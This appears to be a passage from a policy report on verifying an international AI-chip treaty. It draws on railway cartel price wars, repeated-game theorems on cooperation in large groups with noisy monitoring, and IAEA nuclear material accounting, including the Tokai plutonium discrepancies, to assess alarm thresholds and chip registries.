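The cartel began with three railways. The Grand Trunk opened its line in mid-1880, and the Chicago and Atlantic entered in mid-1883 and left in March 1886. Mariuzzo and Walsh give these dates and the number of stable weeks in each year, so the share of time the cartel spent in price wars at each size can be calculated. The last column uses press reports from the period instead of Porter's statistical method. It gives ranges because the yearly totals do not show exactly when in 1883 and 1886 the unstable weeks fell.

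| Railways | Weeks | Weeks at war, Porter's method | Weeks at war, press reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 159 | 37 (23%) | 41–51 (26–32%) |
| 5 | 142 | 45 (32%) | 74–84 (52–59%) |

The rise is weak evidence for the theory. The weeks at war came in a few long spells, so the table has far fewer than 328 independent observations. By Porter's method, the cartel was at peace for the first six months after the fifth railway entered, and it spent as many weeks at war in 1881, with four members, as in 1885, with five. A new member may also start a dispute over market shares that is unrelated to noisy signals. *Optimal cartel trigger strategies and the number of firms* (Briggs, 1996) tested whether the chance of entering or leaving a war depended on the number of railways and called the results inconclusive.

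### How far the analogy carries to states

An AI treaty could have a shared signal like the cartel's price. Suppose inspectors could not measure each country's chips and could only compare the world's chip production with the total that members declare. A gap would show that somebody was hiding chips, but not who. Adding members would not add false alarms, but a cheat would be harder to detect.

In the chip-count example, measuring each state separately caught 58% of cheats among 20 states and 32% among 190. If inspectors had only the total, with every state's errors in it, they would catch about one cheat in six among 20 states and 8% among 190, at the same group false-alarm rate. Separate measurements are better for finding the culprit, even with the stricter thresholds.

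But monitoring each state separately does not guarantee that punishment can be limited to the flagged state. Fink could count every railway's cars, yet the price wars still hit all of them, because a shipper in Chicago could send grain by any line and rivals had to match a low rate. Similarly, if the United States resumes frontier training because it believes that China has cheated, the resulting race also affects the other 18 members of a 20-state treaty. Sanctions aimed only at the flagged state, such as a halt to its chip deliveries, avoid this problem.

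The fixed length of the wars is the feature most worth copying. The railways went back to cooperating after every war, whereas the players in Capitaine and colleagues' game punish forever, and the MIRI draft sets no date for a state that leaves to come back. In the first example of 20 complying states, an agreement that ended at the first alarm was almost certain to collapse within five years. If each alarm instead suspended the agreement for one quarter, during which nobody is reviewed, the limits would be off about 15% of the time and the agreement would survive.

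For AI, however, even a short suspension does lasting damage. Railways can charge the old rate again once a price war ends, but states keep any better models they train during a suspension. If the limits were off 15% of the time, states would finish the 18 months of full-speed work between the frozen frontier and the top of Gan's scale in just under ten years without anyone cheating, and sooner if computing power grew.

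Green and Porter's threat also works only if the cheat can still be punished. A railway that undercut its rivals in March could not escape a price war in April, but a state that used a secret breach to gain a decisive lead might be beyond punishment. This rules out the bottom rows of the trigger table, where a cheat almost always goes unnoticed at first and only the prospect of a very long price war deters it. Alarms have to come inside the response window, which means a looser threshold and more false alarms than a patient cartel would choose.

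Withholding something that members can later give back would be safer, as with the encrypted permission in Plan A. If they held up a flagged state's chip deliveries for one quarter, an honest state flagged by mistake would lose three months of deliveries, and the pause would continue everywhere else. This sanction would have little effect on a country that makes its own chips.

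## How group size limits cooperation when signals are noisy

Holding up one state's chip deliveries punishes only that state, whereas a price war hit every railway in the cartel. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2026) prove in *Repeated Games with Many Players* that this difference matters more as a group grows. Their example of a large group that cooperates successfully is the Federation of Quebec Maple Syrup Producers, a legal cartel of more than 7,000 producers. It monitors each member's sales and, instead of starting a price war when one cheats, punishes that producer, who can face fines, lose syrup and eventually lose the farm.

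### Patience, accidents and information

In the model, *N* players choose in every period whether to cooperate, and the game has no end date. They value a benefit that arrives one period later at δ times what it would be worth now, so 1 − δ is the discount rate. Suppose the players are governments, a period is a quarter, and each government values next quarter's benefits 2.5% less than this quarter's, or about 10% less per year. Then δ is 0.975, and one unit every quarter forever, starting next quarter, is worth δ/(1 − δ), or 39 units today. So if cooperation is worth one unit a quarter, the others can threaten a government that cheats with a loss of at most 39 units.

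A player's outcome can differ from what it chose. For example, a government may order full compliance while smugglers bring in chips that break the limit. Sugaya and Wolitzky assume that every outcome has at least probability π whatever the player chose, and that one player's accidents are independent of another's. Everyone then sees a signal that depends on the outcomes, but nobody sees the other players' intentions.

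They measure how much the signal can reveal by its channel capacity, *C*, a quantity from communication theory. *C* is the most information, in bits, that the signal can give anyone about all the outcomes taken together. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes/no question when both answers are equally likely. Dividing *C* by *N* gives the capacity per head.

The table applies this measure to the earlier chip-count example, which uses nine months of readings to distinguish an honest state with 100,000 chips from a cheating state with 105,000.

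| Bits per state in one review | 2 states | 20 states | 190 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each state's reading, published in full | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| A separate yes/no verdict on each state, group false-alarm rate 5% | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| One yes/no verdict on the whole group | at most 0.5 | at most 0.05 | at most 0.005 |

When inspectors measure each state separately, total information grows with membership and the amount per state stays the same. When they issue one verdict for the whole group, each new member reduces the amount per state. The middle row falls because strict thresholds discard information. For example, a state at 104,000 and a state at 99,000 both count as "no flag". Inspectors could avoid this by giving members the readings and using the threshold only for accusations.

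### When cooperation must fail

Cooperation fails if the capacity per head is far below the discount rate. More exactly, Sugaya and Wolitzky consider any equilibrium, meaning a set of strategies from which no player gains by departing alone. They prove that the gain a player could make by cheating for one period, averaged over all players and over time, is at most

*R* × κ × √(δ/(1 − δ) × *C*/*N*), where κ = √2 × (1 − 2π)/π

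*R* is the difference between a player's best and worst possible results in one period, and one bit counts as 0.69 in *C*. If the limit is close to zero, the players can cooperate only where they would have cooperated anyway.

The argument has three steps. First, a player's choice affects the signal only through that player's outcome, so cheating can change the signal a lot only if the signal reveals a lot about that outcome. Second, because the accidents are independent, what the signal reveals about each player adds up to at most *C*, so the average player's share is at most *C*/*N*. Third, as players become more patient, the strength of the threat of punishment grows only with the square root of 1/(1 − δ). Patient players can wait for a long review before they punish anyone, but more accidents happen during a long review, so any single act of cheating is less likely to change the result.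 In the quarterly example, the strength of the threat is about 6 rather than 39.

This result depends on noise. Without accidents, a single alarm that rings whenever anybody cheats would deter cheating in a group of any size. If each member has a 1% chance of an accidental breach, the alarm often rings when nobody has cheated, as the first table of group false-alarm rates shows. One deliberate breach then raises the chance of an alarm by 81 percentage points among 20 members but by only 15 among 190. Among 1,000, the alarm almost always rings whether or not anyone cheats. For a given discount rate, the information needed to support cooperation grows in proportion to the number of members.

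The formula itself does not rule out full compliance in a treaty of 2, 20 or 190 states, even one with very poor monitoring. With π at 10% and the quarterly discount rate of 2.5%, a treaty with one yes/no verdict for the whole group would need about 3,500 members before the limit fell below *R*. If cheating for one quarter gains a state a tenth of *R*, the formula does not rule out full compliance until there are about 350,000 members.

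### When cooperation can succeed

Sugaya and Wolitzky also prove a near converse for monitoring that gives a separate signal for each player. It requires that cheating be visible in the cheat's own signal. They measure visibility by taking the change that cheating causes in the probability of each possible signal, squaring it, dividing by the original probability and adding up the results. The total must be at least some minimum η, and signals with a probability below η do not count, so detection cannot rest on extremely rare evidence. If (1 − δ) × ln(*N*)/η is close enough to zero, players can sustain almost any outcome that leaves each of them comfortably better off than no cooperation.

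The condition depends on the number of players only through its logarithm, which is 0.7 for two states, 3.0 for 20 and 5.2 for 190. If the tests on each state stay equally good, the discount rate must be about 1.75 times lower with 190 members than with 20 to meet the condition equally well. If inspectors instead tighten the thresholds to hold the group false-alarm rate at 5%, η falls from about 0.33 to 0.10, and the discount rate must be nearly six times lower.

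In the proof, players divide time into long blocks. During each block, a player builds up rewards and penalties based only on signals about that player, and the group settles them in the next block. Good and bad luck mostly cancel over a block. But occasionally a player's luck is so extreme that the next block is too short to settle all the rewards or penalties due. That player then has no reason to cooperate, and everyone's behaviour has to change until the block ends. This becomes more likely as the number of players grows, which is where the logarithm comes from. So even with individual penalties, bad luck can make cooperation break down for the whole group, although patient players can make this as rare as they like by using longer blocks.

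### Two audits or a hundred and ninety

An earlier version of the paper has a simpler form. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2021), in *Repeated Games with Many Players*, let *K* be the amount of information that the signal provides in each period. Cooperation fails if (1 − δ) × *N*/*K* is large. It can succeed if (1 − δ) × *N* × ln(*N*)/*K* is small and inspectors audit players at random. An audit that reveals one yes/no outcome counts as 0.69 units of *K*. At a discount rate of 2.5% a quarter, the two tests give these numbers:

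| Audits each quarter | Test | 2 states | 20 states | 190 states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two in all | Fails if large | 0.04 | 0.36 | 3.4 |
| Two in all | Can succeed if small | 0.03 | 1.1 | 18 |
| Every state | Fails if large | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Every state | Can succeed if small | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.19 |

Going from 20 members to 190 makes the outlook for cooperation much worse if the number of inspectors stays fixed, but barely matters if the inspectorate grows with the membership. Both results describe what happens as the numbers go to extremes, so they give no exact cut-off for "large" or "small". A value of 18 is a warning and 0.19 is encouraging, but neither is conclusive.

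The logarithm also appears in the time it takes to audit every member at least once. If each state has a 10% chance of an audit each quarter, it waits ten quarters on average for its first one. Auditing every member would take about 35 quarters on average with 20 members and about 56 with 190, so 9.5 times as many members take only about 1.6 times as long.

Inspectors could give the average player more influence over the signal than random audits do by dividing the players into groups and reporting only whether each group had more breaches than normal. But each report would then have to change many players' prospects at once, and Sugaya and Wolitzky show that each player's prospects could then change only a little. An audit reaches few players but can have large consequences for each of them. The smaller influence and larger consequences cancel out, so random auditing does about as well as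 any other use of the same amount of information, up to the factor of ln(*N*).

### Groups in which nobody leaves a trace

*An Anti-Folk Theorem for Large Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring* (Pai, Roth and Ullman, 2014) gives a related, sharper limit when inspectors are few. It uses differential privacy, a standard that computer scientists developed for databases. Published statistics meet the standard if adding or changing one person's record barely alters what anyone would see. In a game, the signal meets it if one player's choice barely alters the probability of any signal. A change in that choice can raise the probability to at most e^ε times its original value, plus γ, where ε and γ are numbers that set how strict the standard is.

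If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, no player in such an equilibrium can be passing up a one-period gain larger than

δ/(1 − δ) × (ε + γ)

This limit holds because only fear of punishment stops a player from taking the gain, and cheating can raise the chance of punishment only slightly. It applies to every player in every period, whereas Sugaya and Wolitzky's limit is an average.

Auditing *k* players out of *n* at random gives ε = 0 and γ = *k*/*n*. With two audits a quarter among 190 states, the formula gives 39 × 2/190, or 0.41. No agreement could deter a state that gains more than 41% of the payoff range by cheating for a quarter. Among 20 states the limit is 3.9 times that range, so it has no effect, because no gain can exceed the range.

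Pai and colleagues give examples in which the limit shrinks towards zero as players join. In one, players learn only what share of the group took each action, with an error of fixed size. In another, players see a market price disturbed by random demand, as in Green and Porter's model of a cartel. Pai and colleagues conclude from this example that a cartel with many firms may be impossible. The same problem would arise if inspectors published only blurred national totals to protect commercial secrets and governments had nothing else to act on. It does not arise when each state is tested separately. A test that flags honest states 1% of the time and cheats 80% of the time responds just as strongly to a breach in a treaty with 190 members as in one with two.

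### Punishing everyone together

David Hume, whom Sugaya and Wolitzky quote, thought that two neighbours could agree to drain a meadow because each knew that his failure would end the project, but that a thousand people could not. To study the threat of collective failure, Sugaya and Wolitzky use what they call co-linear equilibria, in which everyone's prospects move together in fixed proportions. The usual example is a price war in a cartel.

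Cooperation of this kind is impossible in a large group unless 1/(1 − δ) is exponentially large compared with *N*, even if everyone sees every outcome perfectly. The best collective rule counts the bad outcomes and punishes everybody if there are too many. As the group grows, one player's cheating becomes less likely to push the count over the threshold.

Suppose, for example, that an agreement gives each state one unit a quarter and that a state gains another half unit by cheating. A complying state has a bad outcome 10% of the time, a cheating state has one 90% of the time, and everyone sees all outcomes. The table uses the strictest threshold at which the punishment needed to deter cheating is at most 39 units.

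| | 2 states | 20 states | 190 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of bad outcomes if all comply | 0.2 | 2 | 19 |
| Punish everyone at | 2 | 6 | 27 |
| Chance of punishment each quarter if all comply | 1% | 1.1% | 4.0% |
| Added chance if one state cheats (percentage points) | 8 | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| Punishment needed to deter, in units | 6 | 23 | 29 |
| Share of the agreement's benefits lost to mistaken punishment | 6% | 26% | 114% |

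With 190 states and a discount rate of 2.5% a quarter, the losses from mistaken punishments exceed the agreement's benefits, and no other threshold does better than break even. For any threshold to work, the discount rate would have to fall to about 0.1% a quarter, and even then the states would lose nearly 90% of the benefits.

Now suppose that the others punish only the state with the bad outcome. A penalty of 0.625 units is enough to deter cheating, because cheating raises the chance of being punished by 80 percentage points. A complying state is punished 10% of the time, so it loses about 6% of its benefits, whether the treaty has 2, 20 or 190 members. This is the strongest theoretical reason to think that group size matters less when punishment is aimed at one state.

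### Who has something to gain by cheating

Collective punishment can still work in a large group if only a few members are tempted to cheat. Sugaya and Wolitzky describe one seller and any number of buyers. The seller can save money by delivering poor quality, while the buyers only decide whether to buy. If poor quality sometimes makes all the buyers stop buying permanently, the seller has a reason to deliver good quality, however many buyers there are. In their example, with a 10% accident rate, everyone keeps 87.5% of the full benefit if δ is at least about 0.59.

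In an AI treaty with 190 members, perhaps only a few would be tempted to cheat. If only the United States and China could gain by breaking a limit on very large training runs, the other 188 members would make deterrence almost no harder, though inspecting them could still produce false alarms. The effect of adding members therefore depends on which states are tempted, and that could change as dangerous AI requires less computation and more states can afford it.

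All this assumes that every member responds to incentives. Sugaya and Wolitzky note in their conclusion that a small fraction of players may be irrational or may not understand what the others expect. Their paper *Bad Apples in Symmetric Repeated Games* starts from the point that a large group probably contains some defectors, so cooperation requires a way to punish them without punishing the rest. If each state has a 2% chance of being a committed defector, a treaty has a 4% chance of including at least one with two members, 33% with 20 and 98% with 190. A rule that suspends the treaty for everyone after a proven breach would then almost certainly fail with 190 members, even with perfect monitoring.

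Limiting retaliation to the defector would be hardest if that state were the United States or China, because its main rival might start racing to develop AI too, whatever the treaty said.

### What the theorems assume

The assumption that fits AI monitoring worst is that accidents are independent, because shared sales records and software can cause errors in many states at once. Sugaya and Wolitzky allow for accidents that are shared within separate groups of players, by multiplying *C* by the size of the groups. If all the players form one group, the impossibility result no longer depends on the number of players, so it no longer shows that size is an obstacle, though shared errors can still do harm. Their positive result assumes that signals about different players are independent once the outcomes are fixed, and they do not know whether it holds without that assumption.

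The positive result assumes that every player sees the same signals. The impossibility result does not need this assumption, and also covers a game in which only a mediator sees the signals and privately advises each player. In practice, governments would combine an inspectorate's findings with secret intelligence, so two members could reach opposite conclusions about the same state.

The proof also assumes that the game repeats forever on the same terms. A 36-month pause has a last month, after which states have nothing to lose by cheating, and in Gan's model of such a pause, the time available to catch a breach shrinks as computing power grows. The proof's long blocks need many periods for rewards and penalties to even out. A government with ten quarters left before a rival's breach becomes decisive can't wait that long.

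Treaties may also lack penalties that they can adjust for each member. The Quebec federation can seize syrup because a government backs it, but no one could impound a nuclear power's data centres without risking war. The positive theorems show that cooperation would hold if every member expected the others to follow the rules, including the rules for punishment. They do not predict that governments would find the right strategies. There is little direct evidence on whether people in large groups find such strategies, and Sugaya and Wolitzky call for more. In the one laboratory experiment with public monitoring that they cite, by Camera, Casari and Bigoni, larger groups cooperated less.

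The theorems assume a fixed limit on what a player can gain or lose in one period, however many players there are. Sugaya and Wolitzky note that their positive result fails for firms that can win a whole market by undercutting their rivals if the market grows with the number of firms. A decisive lead in AI could be a similar prize if it gave the winner power over every other state. Each new member would then make cheating more attractive, and good separate measurements of every member would not be enough to guarantee cooperation.

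## Statistical alarms in nuclear material accounts

The theorems on large groups are an argument for agreements that measure each member separately. The largest working example is nuclear safeguards, through which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not turn civilian uranium and plutonium into weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, obliges every member without nuclear weapons to accept these checks on all its peaceful nuclear material. Inspectors compare a state's records with their own measurements. Because both contain errors, honest states sometimes appear to have lost material.

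### Closing a balance

Operators divide each plant into accounting areas and periodically measure everything in them, usually once a year. In the current edition of its safeguards glossary, IAEA (2022) defines the "material unaccounted for" in one area over one period as

MUF = (opening stock + additions − removals) − closing stock

The amount in brackets is how much material should be there according to the records. In a plant that handles only whole items, such as sealed fuel assemblies, MUF should be zero, and anything else points to a mistake. In a plant that handles powders or liquids, inspectors expect a nonzero MUF every time. MUF can also be negative, which means that inspectors measured more material than the records show.

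The Agency publishes the measurement error it considers achievable for each type of plant. The standard deviation is 0.2% for uranium enrichment, 0.5% for making plutonium fuel, 1% for extracting plutonium from spent fuel and 25% for waste stores. The Agency also sets a "significant quantity" for each material, roughly the amount from which somebody might make one bomb. For plutonium it is 8 kilograms, which allows for losses in manufacture.

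If a fuel plant starts the year with 200 kg of plutonium, receives 700 kg and sends out 690 kg, it should have 210 kg left. If staff measure 204 kg, MUF is 6 kg. If the 0.5% error applies to the year's 700 kg, the standard deviation is 3.5 kg. Even if no plutonium had been diverted, the plant would show a loss this large or larger about 4% of the time.

Whether 6 kg raises an alarm depends on the false-alarm rate, which the IAEA chooses before the test. The 2001 edition of its glossary put this rate at "0.05 or less", and the 2022 edition gives 1% as an example. The glossary also describes tests that allow two or three standard deviations. The table applies these choices to the example plant, testing only for losses.

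| False-alarm rate per balance | Alarm threshold | Chance of detecting a loss of 8 kg |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.8 kg | 74% |
| 2.3% (two standard deviations) | 7.0 kg | 61% |
| 1% | 8.1 kg | 48% |
| 0.13% (three standard deviations) | 10.5 kg | 24% |

The 6 kg would raise an alarm only in the first row. None of the rows reaches 90%, the highest of the three detection levels (20%, 50% and 90%) that inspectors commonly use to decide how many items to check. With a 1% false-alarm rate, the balance could reach 90% detection only in a plant that handled less than about 440 kg a year.

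Errors are much larger at large plants. A plant that extracted 8,000 kg of plutonium a year with a 1% error would have a standard deviation of 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. With a 1% false-alarm rate, a loss would have to reach about 290 kg to have a 90% chance of being detected in the yearly balance. The Wisconsin Project, an American group that campaigns against the spread of nuclear weapons, argued in its testimony *Proposed Nuclear Trade Agreement with Japan* that a 1% error on the scores of tons Japan planned to extract would leave enough plutonium unaccounted for to build hundreds of bombs. That is right if the error is always in the same direction. If it varied independently from year to year, 20 years of extracting 8,000 kg a year would leave a typical gap of about 360 kg, enough for 45 bombs, instead of 1,600 kg, enough for 200.

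### What the balance cannot catch

A state that steals plutonium can hide the theft in two ways. It can record the loss honestly and hope that everyone blames measurement error, or it can falsify the records so that the books balance. If it falsifies the records, only an inspector who measures the containers will find the gap, so a balanced account doesn't prove that the state is honest.

Inspectors choose how many containers to measure with the formula

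*n* = *N* × (1 − β^(1/*D*))

where *N* is the number of containers, β is the accepted chance of missing the theft, and *D* is the smallest number of containers that a thief would have to empty to get a significant quantity. If a store has 200 containers of 2 kg each, *D* is 4, and inspectors have to check 88 containers for a 90% chance of opening at least one empty one. A 50% chance takes 32 containers and a 20% chance takes 11. A thief who took a little from every container would leave none of them empty, so some of the checks have to be precise measurements.

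Cameras and seals monitor nuclear material between inspectors' visits. According to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026), the Agency maintained nearly 1,400 cameras and verified more than 24,000 seals in 2025. Seals can also cause false alarms. The 2001 glossary listed a lost or damaged seal as a possible sign of diversion. If one seal in a thousand broke by accident, inspectors would have about 24 to explain each year.

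### Many plants and many months

Both editions of the glossary define the false-alarm rate without reference to the number of plants. Suppose the Agency closes 100 balances a year at plants that handle powders and liquids, none of which is diverting material. A 1% rate would produce one false alarm a year on average, and a 5% rate would produce five. The Agency also tests differences between shippers and receivers, differences between operators and inspectors, and trends over several years, so the total number of tests is higher.

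The Agency could instead raise the threshold for every plant, as in the corrections described earlier. To keep the chance of any false alarm among the 100 plants at 5%, it would have to raise the example plant's threshold to 11.5 kg, and its chance of detecting an 8 kg loss there would fall to 16%. The glossary gives a more practical reason for choosing a low false alarm rate, which is to limit the number of false leads that staff have to investigate. A rate chosen this way depends on how many investigations the inspectorate can carry out.

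Timing is a harder problem, because the Agency wants to detect a theft before a bomb can be ready. Turning plutonium metal into bomb components takes 7 to 10 days. Pure plutonium compounds take one to three weeks, and plutonium in spent fuel takes one to three months. In 2001 the Agency's standard goals were to detect a sudden diversion within one month for separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium, three months for the same materials in spent fuel, and one year for material that needs further enrichment or irradiation. Inspectors could therefore meet a goal in full and still detect the diversion after the components had been made.

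Closing the balance every month instead of every year helps less than one might expect. Suppose that in the example plant each stock measurement has a standard deviation of 2 kg, and the measurements of a year's transfers have a combined standard deviation of 2.1 kg. A yearly balance then has a standard deviation of 3.5 kg, as before, but a monthly balance still has a standard deviation of 2.9 kg, because each month needs two stock measurements.

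If inspectors split a 1% false-alarm rate over twelve monthly tests, they catch a thief who takes all 8 kg in one month about 35% of the time. If the thief takes two thirds of a kilogram each month, the tests catch the theft only about 2% of the time. A single test on the year's total loss would catch either thief 48% of the time, because most of the monthly errors cancel. If staff overestimate the stock at the end of June, June's loss looks too small and July's looks too big by the same amount. Only the errors in the transfers and in the first and last stock measurements remain.

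The theory of inspection games, to which Rudolf Avenhaus and Morton Canty contributed much, treats this as a contest in which the inspector chooses a test and the state chooses how to spread the theft over time. In the example, the state's best plan against an inspector who uses all the monthly figures is to take about 2.8 kg in each of the first and last months, whose errors do not cancel, and 0.23 kg in each month between. Against that plan, no test with the same false-alarm rate is more likely to detect the theft than the test on the year's total. But that test may not produce an alarm until December, eleven months after the theft began.

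The Agency therefore relies on interim inspections between balances to catch sudden removals, and on the balance itself to catch slow ones. It also adds up MUF over several years and looks for trends. But the standard deviation grows with the length of the period. Over five years it reaches 5.4 kg in the example, so a thief who spreads 8 kg over the whole period faces only a 20% chance of detection at the 1% level.

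Some plants update their accounts almost continuously, a practice the Agency calls near real time accountancy. Sequential tests like the evidence ratio described earlier suit these plants if the tests allow for the link between one month's error and the next. As in the chip-count example, the tests cannot correct for a lasting error, such as a scale that always reads low.

### From a gap in the books to the Board

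An alarm starts an inquiry. The Agency uses the term "discrepancy" for any inconsistency within a plant's records, or between the records and what inspectors see. Inspectors look for innocent causes, such as copying mistakes, which the standard deviation of MUF does not account for. If they find a faulty container, they calculate a further sample to check. They can also recompute MUF from their own measurements instead of the operator's.

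Under the 2001 rules, a discrepancy of one significant quantity or more could count as an "anomaly", a condition that might result from diversion. A fixed amount works badly as a statistical threshold. A plant with no diversion and a standard deviation of 80 kg in its material balance would show a loss of 8 kg (one significant quantity of plutonium) or more in about 46% of years. The 2022 edition refers to "a significant inventory difference" and gives no amount.

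The state learns of the problem early because the Agency normally reports to it within 60 days of each inspection, listing any discrepancies and whether they have been resolved. A second statement gives the MUF for the whole period, usually within 60 days of the end of the month in which inspectors verified the stock. Meanwhile, a team at headquarters weighs the discrepancy against everything else the Agency knows about the state. The Board of Governors, which consists of member governments, receives a report on all states once a year and can act under the Agency's statute if a state may have broken its agreement.

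Iran is an example of a case that reached the Board. The governors asked the Director General for a full account of possible undeclared material there, and he delivered it as the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). That dispute concerned material and activities that Iran might never have declared, whereas an imbalance in declared stocks starts at the lowest stage of escalation.

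The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) verifies nuclear material in nearly every country. For 2024, it reported more than 3,000 verification activities in 190 states, at over 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations. Sada El-Balad's *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم*, an Egyptian news report on the Agency's statement for 2025, gives nearly 3,000 activities in 190 states, at more than 1,400 places, though Xinhua counts 191 states. If one activity in a hundred produced a false lead, inspectors would have about 30 a year to clear up. That rate is a guess, and outsiders can't check it because the Agency does not appear to publish how many discrepancies it resolves.

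Of the 138 states that had accepted the International Atomic Energy Agency's fullest inspection rights, the Agency concluded for 2025 that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use in 75. For the other 63, it drew that conclusion only for declared material, because it was still evaluating whether they had undeclared material. It was not accusing those states of a violation. If inspectors under an AI treaty could only clear a state or flag it, many unfinished inquiries would become alarms.

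States in the group of 75 can also receive lighter inspection and longer detection times. This makes sense statistically because fewer of their alarms are likely to be real, but a state under suspicion will resent being treated differently.

### Seventy kilograms at Tokai

In May 1994 the Nuclear Control Institute, a Washington campaign group, reported that about 70 kg of plutonium was unaccounted for at a fuel plant at Tokai-mura, Japan. The Independent's *Japan's missing plutonium* reported that this was enough for nine bombs and that the group had asked the State Department to seek the plant's closure. In its letter the group put the gap at 10% of the plutonium passing through the plant each year, which would make the yearly throughput about 700 kg, the same as in the worked example.

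Japanese officials confirmed the amount on 10 May. According to *PU no longer unaccounted for?* (1994), by the Amsterdam anti-nuclear network WISE, they said the plutonium had settled as dust inside 17 glove boxes, the sealed chambers in which staff handle the powder. "We never expected so much plutonium would remain stuck in the production line," said a spokesman for the operator, a government-funded corporation.

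The plant had opened in 1988, so the dust had built up over about six years. Random error could not explain the discrepancy. If the plant had handled 700 kg in each of six years and its errors had varied independently, the total error would have had a standard deviation of less than 9 kg. The alarm correctly showed that material was not where it was recorded. It was false only as a sign of cheating, and a stricter threshold would not have prevented it.

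Much of the detail comes from North Korea, a hostile party that was itself suspected of hiding plutonium. It protested on 3 June, and the Agency circulated the text with press extracts as *Communication Dated 3 June 1994 Received from the Permanent Mission* (IAEA, 1994). North Korea complained that the Agency had defended Japan in a press release, claiming that it already knew about the plutonium and that the plutonium remained under safeguards. North Korea also demanded that the Board discuss the case. One extract reports that South Korea also asked Japan for an explanation, and that Japan promised to investigate with the Agency's experts present.

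The instruments that measured plutonium stuck in the equipment had an error of 5–10%, which on 70 kg is 3.5 to 7 kg, close to a significant quantity. The Nuclear Control Institute argued that the Agency therefore could not rule out, with the confidence its own standards required, that somebody had taken enough for a bomb. Jinzaburo Takagi, a Japanese critic of his country's plutonium programme, thought diversion unlikely but warned in The Christian Science Monitor's *Japan Seeks To Dispel Any Notion Of Plutonium Discrepancy* that other countries might suspect it if the Agency could not locate the material exactly.

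According to the Institute's letter, the Agency had told Japan that the plant needed a clean-out and a fresh inventory. That work appears to have taken about two and a half years. Late in 1996 the operator reported that it had recovered all but roughly 10 kg, still about one significant quantity.

The case caused no treaty crisis, partly because the plutonium was in a known building, and anyone who doubted the explanation could have the boxes opened and the dust weighed. No rule required other states to respond to an alarm of a given size, so they did not have to choose between punishing Japan and ignoring the rules. The Agency also kept control of the judgement by saying publicly that the material was under safeguards.

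Politics also helped keep the response calm. The governments best placed to escalate were friendly to Japan, and the one that protested loudest had little credibility on the subject. The Christian Science Monitor noted that even a hint of missing plutonium put Japan in an awkward position as it pressed North Korea to account for its own. A similar gap in an unfriendly country might have gone straight to the Board. The calm at Tokai is therefore evidence that *q*, the chance that a false alarm ends an agreement, can be low, but it is weaker evidence about an agreement between rivals.

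### A larger gap at the plant that supplied the plutonium

Nine years later, another plant at Tokai-mura, which extracts plutonium from spent fuel, had a gap three times as large. Dawn reported in January 2003 that the plant had extracted 6,890 kg since 1977, 206 kg less than the original estimate. The gap is about 3% of the total, three times the error the Agency considers achievable.

The explanation came in pieces. The Japan Times' *Tokai plutonium removal figures revised* (2003) gives the ministry's account that April:

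- 106 kg had gone into highly radioactive waste;
- 29 kg had decayed in storage;
- 12 kg was probably stuck in discarded fuel tubes;
- 59 kg remained unexplained.

The remainder is more than seven significant quantities, but it is only about 0.8% of the plutonium, which is within the plant's expected error if that error always ran in the same direction. The government said the Agency had endorsed the findings. UN News (2003) had already reported in January that the Agency remained confident that nobody had diverted any material and blamed poor measurement of the waste in the past.

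False waste figures can also hide a theft. The Agency's glossary warns that an operator can use unverified waste figures to bring MUF to any level it wants. A government that distrusted Japan could have read the revised figures as a cover story, and independent measurement was the defence against that charge. The Agency had been sampling the liquid waste at random under a 1996 agreement, and it expected the corrected amounts to match its own data.

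Outsiders had less information. In its 2004 figures, Japan listed losses of 9 kg at the fuel plant and 4 kg at the extraction plant in a category that combined transfers to waste with material unaccounted for. *Japan's Separated Plutonium Inventory (as at 2004)*, by the Japanese anti-nuclear group CNIC, reports that the separate amounts became public only after a member of parliament asked.

### From plutonium to chips

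Chips should be easier to account for than plutonium powder. They are separate objects, many with serial numbers, so a data centre's material unaccounted for (MUF) should be zero. Inspectors would also need to check only a small sample. Suppose a register lists 1,000 racks of 72 chips, and a state has secretly emptied 70 racks, moving about 5,000 chips. By the sampling formula, inspectors who opened 33 racks at random would have a 90% chance of finding an empty one. Most false alarms would then come from paperwork errors, for which the nuclear system has some useful remedies.

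Broken chips that staff discard without a certificate would leave gaps in the MIRI draft's register. Nuclear accounts have a category called "retained waste" for material that cannot be recovered for the time being. This material stays on site under safeguards but outside the plant's working inventory. A similar category for failed chips would close many of the gaps in the register, as long as inspectors could check that the chips no longer worked.

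Shipments in transit are another source of error. The Agency matches each shipment against the receipt reported by the other side and sends states a list of mismatches. It leaves out differences below about 0.002 significant quantities, or 16 grams of plutonium. A chip registry could apply the same rule and give both parties several months to correct their records before anyone treats a mismatch as suspicious.

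The Agency also learns the real size of its errors by comparing operators' and inspectors' measurements over many inspections. A new AI inspectorate would have no such history, so any threshold it set in its first years would be partly a guess. A trial period in which alarms led only to further checks would supply the missing data.

The time limits are much harder to copy. Stolen plutonium must be converted before it is useful, and the Agency based its detection goals on that delay, but a diverted chip can be used as soon as it is plugged in. A 60-day reporting cycle would be too slow to catch a banned training run that takes two or three days. A cleanup as long as Tokai's two and a half years would also be unacceptable, because a missing chip may be running, whereas plutonium stuck to the wall of a glove box is harmless.

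The significant quantity for plutonium was 8 kg in both 2001 and 2022. A significant quantity of chips would have to shrink every year as training methods improved, so inspectors would need increasingly precise accounts.

Even perfect accounts cover only what a state declares. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* describes how the Agency's earlier system, which concentrated on declared plants, repeatedly failed to detect secret ones. Iraq came close to a bomb despite inspections, and governments strengthened the system afterwards. The paper also notes that uranium and plutonium are unusually easy to track because they are rare and give off radiation. Chips have no such signature, so a hidden data centre would be harder to find than an equally important hidden stock of plutonium. Chip accounts would also miss any misuse of declared chips.

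## The nuclear test ban and the Chemical Weapons Convention: from suspicion to inspection

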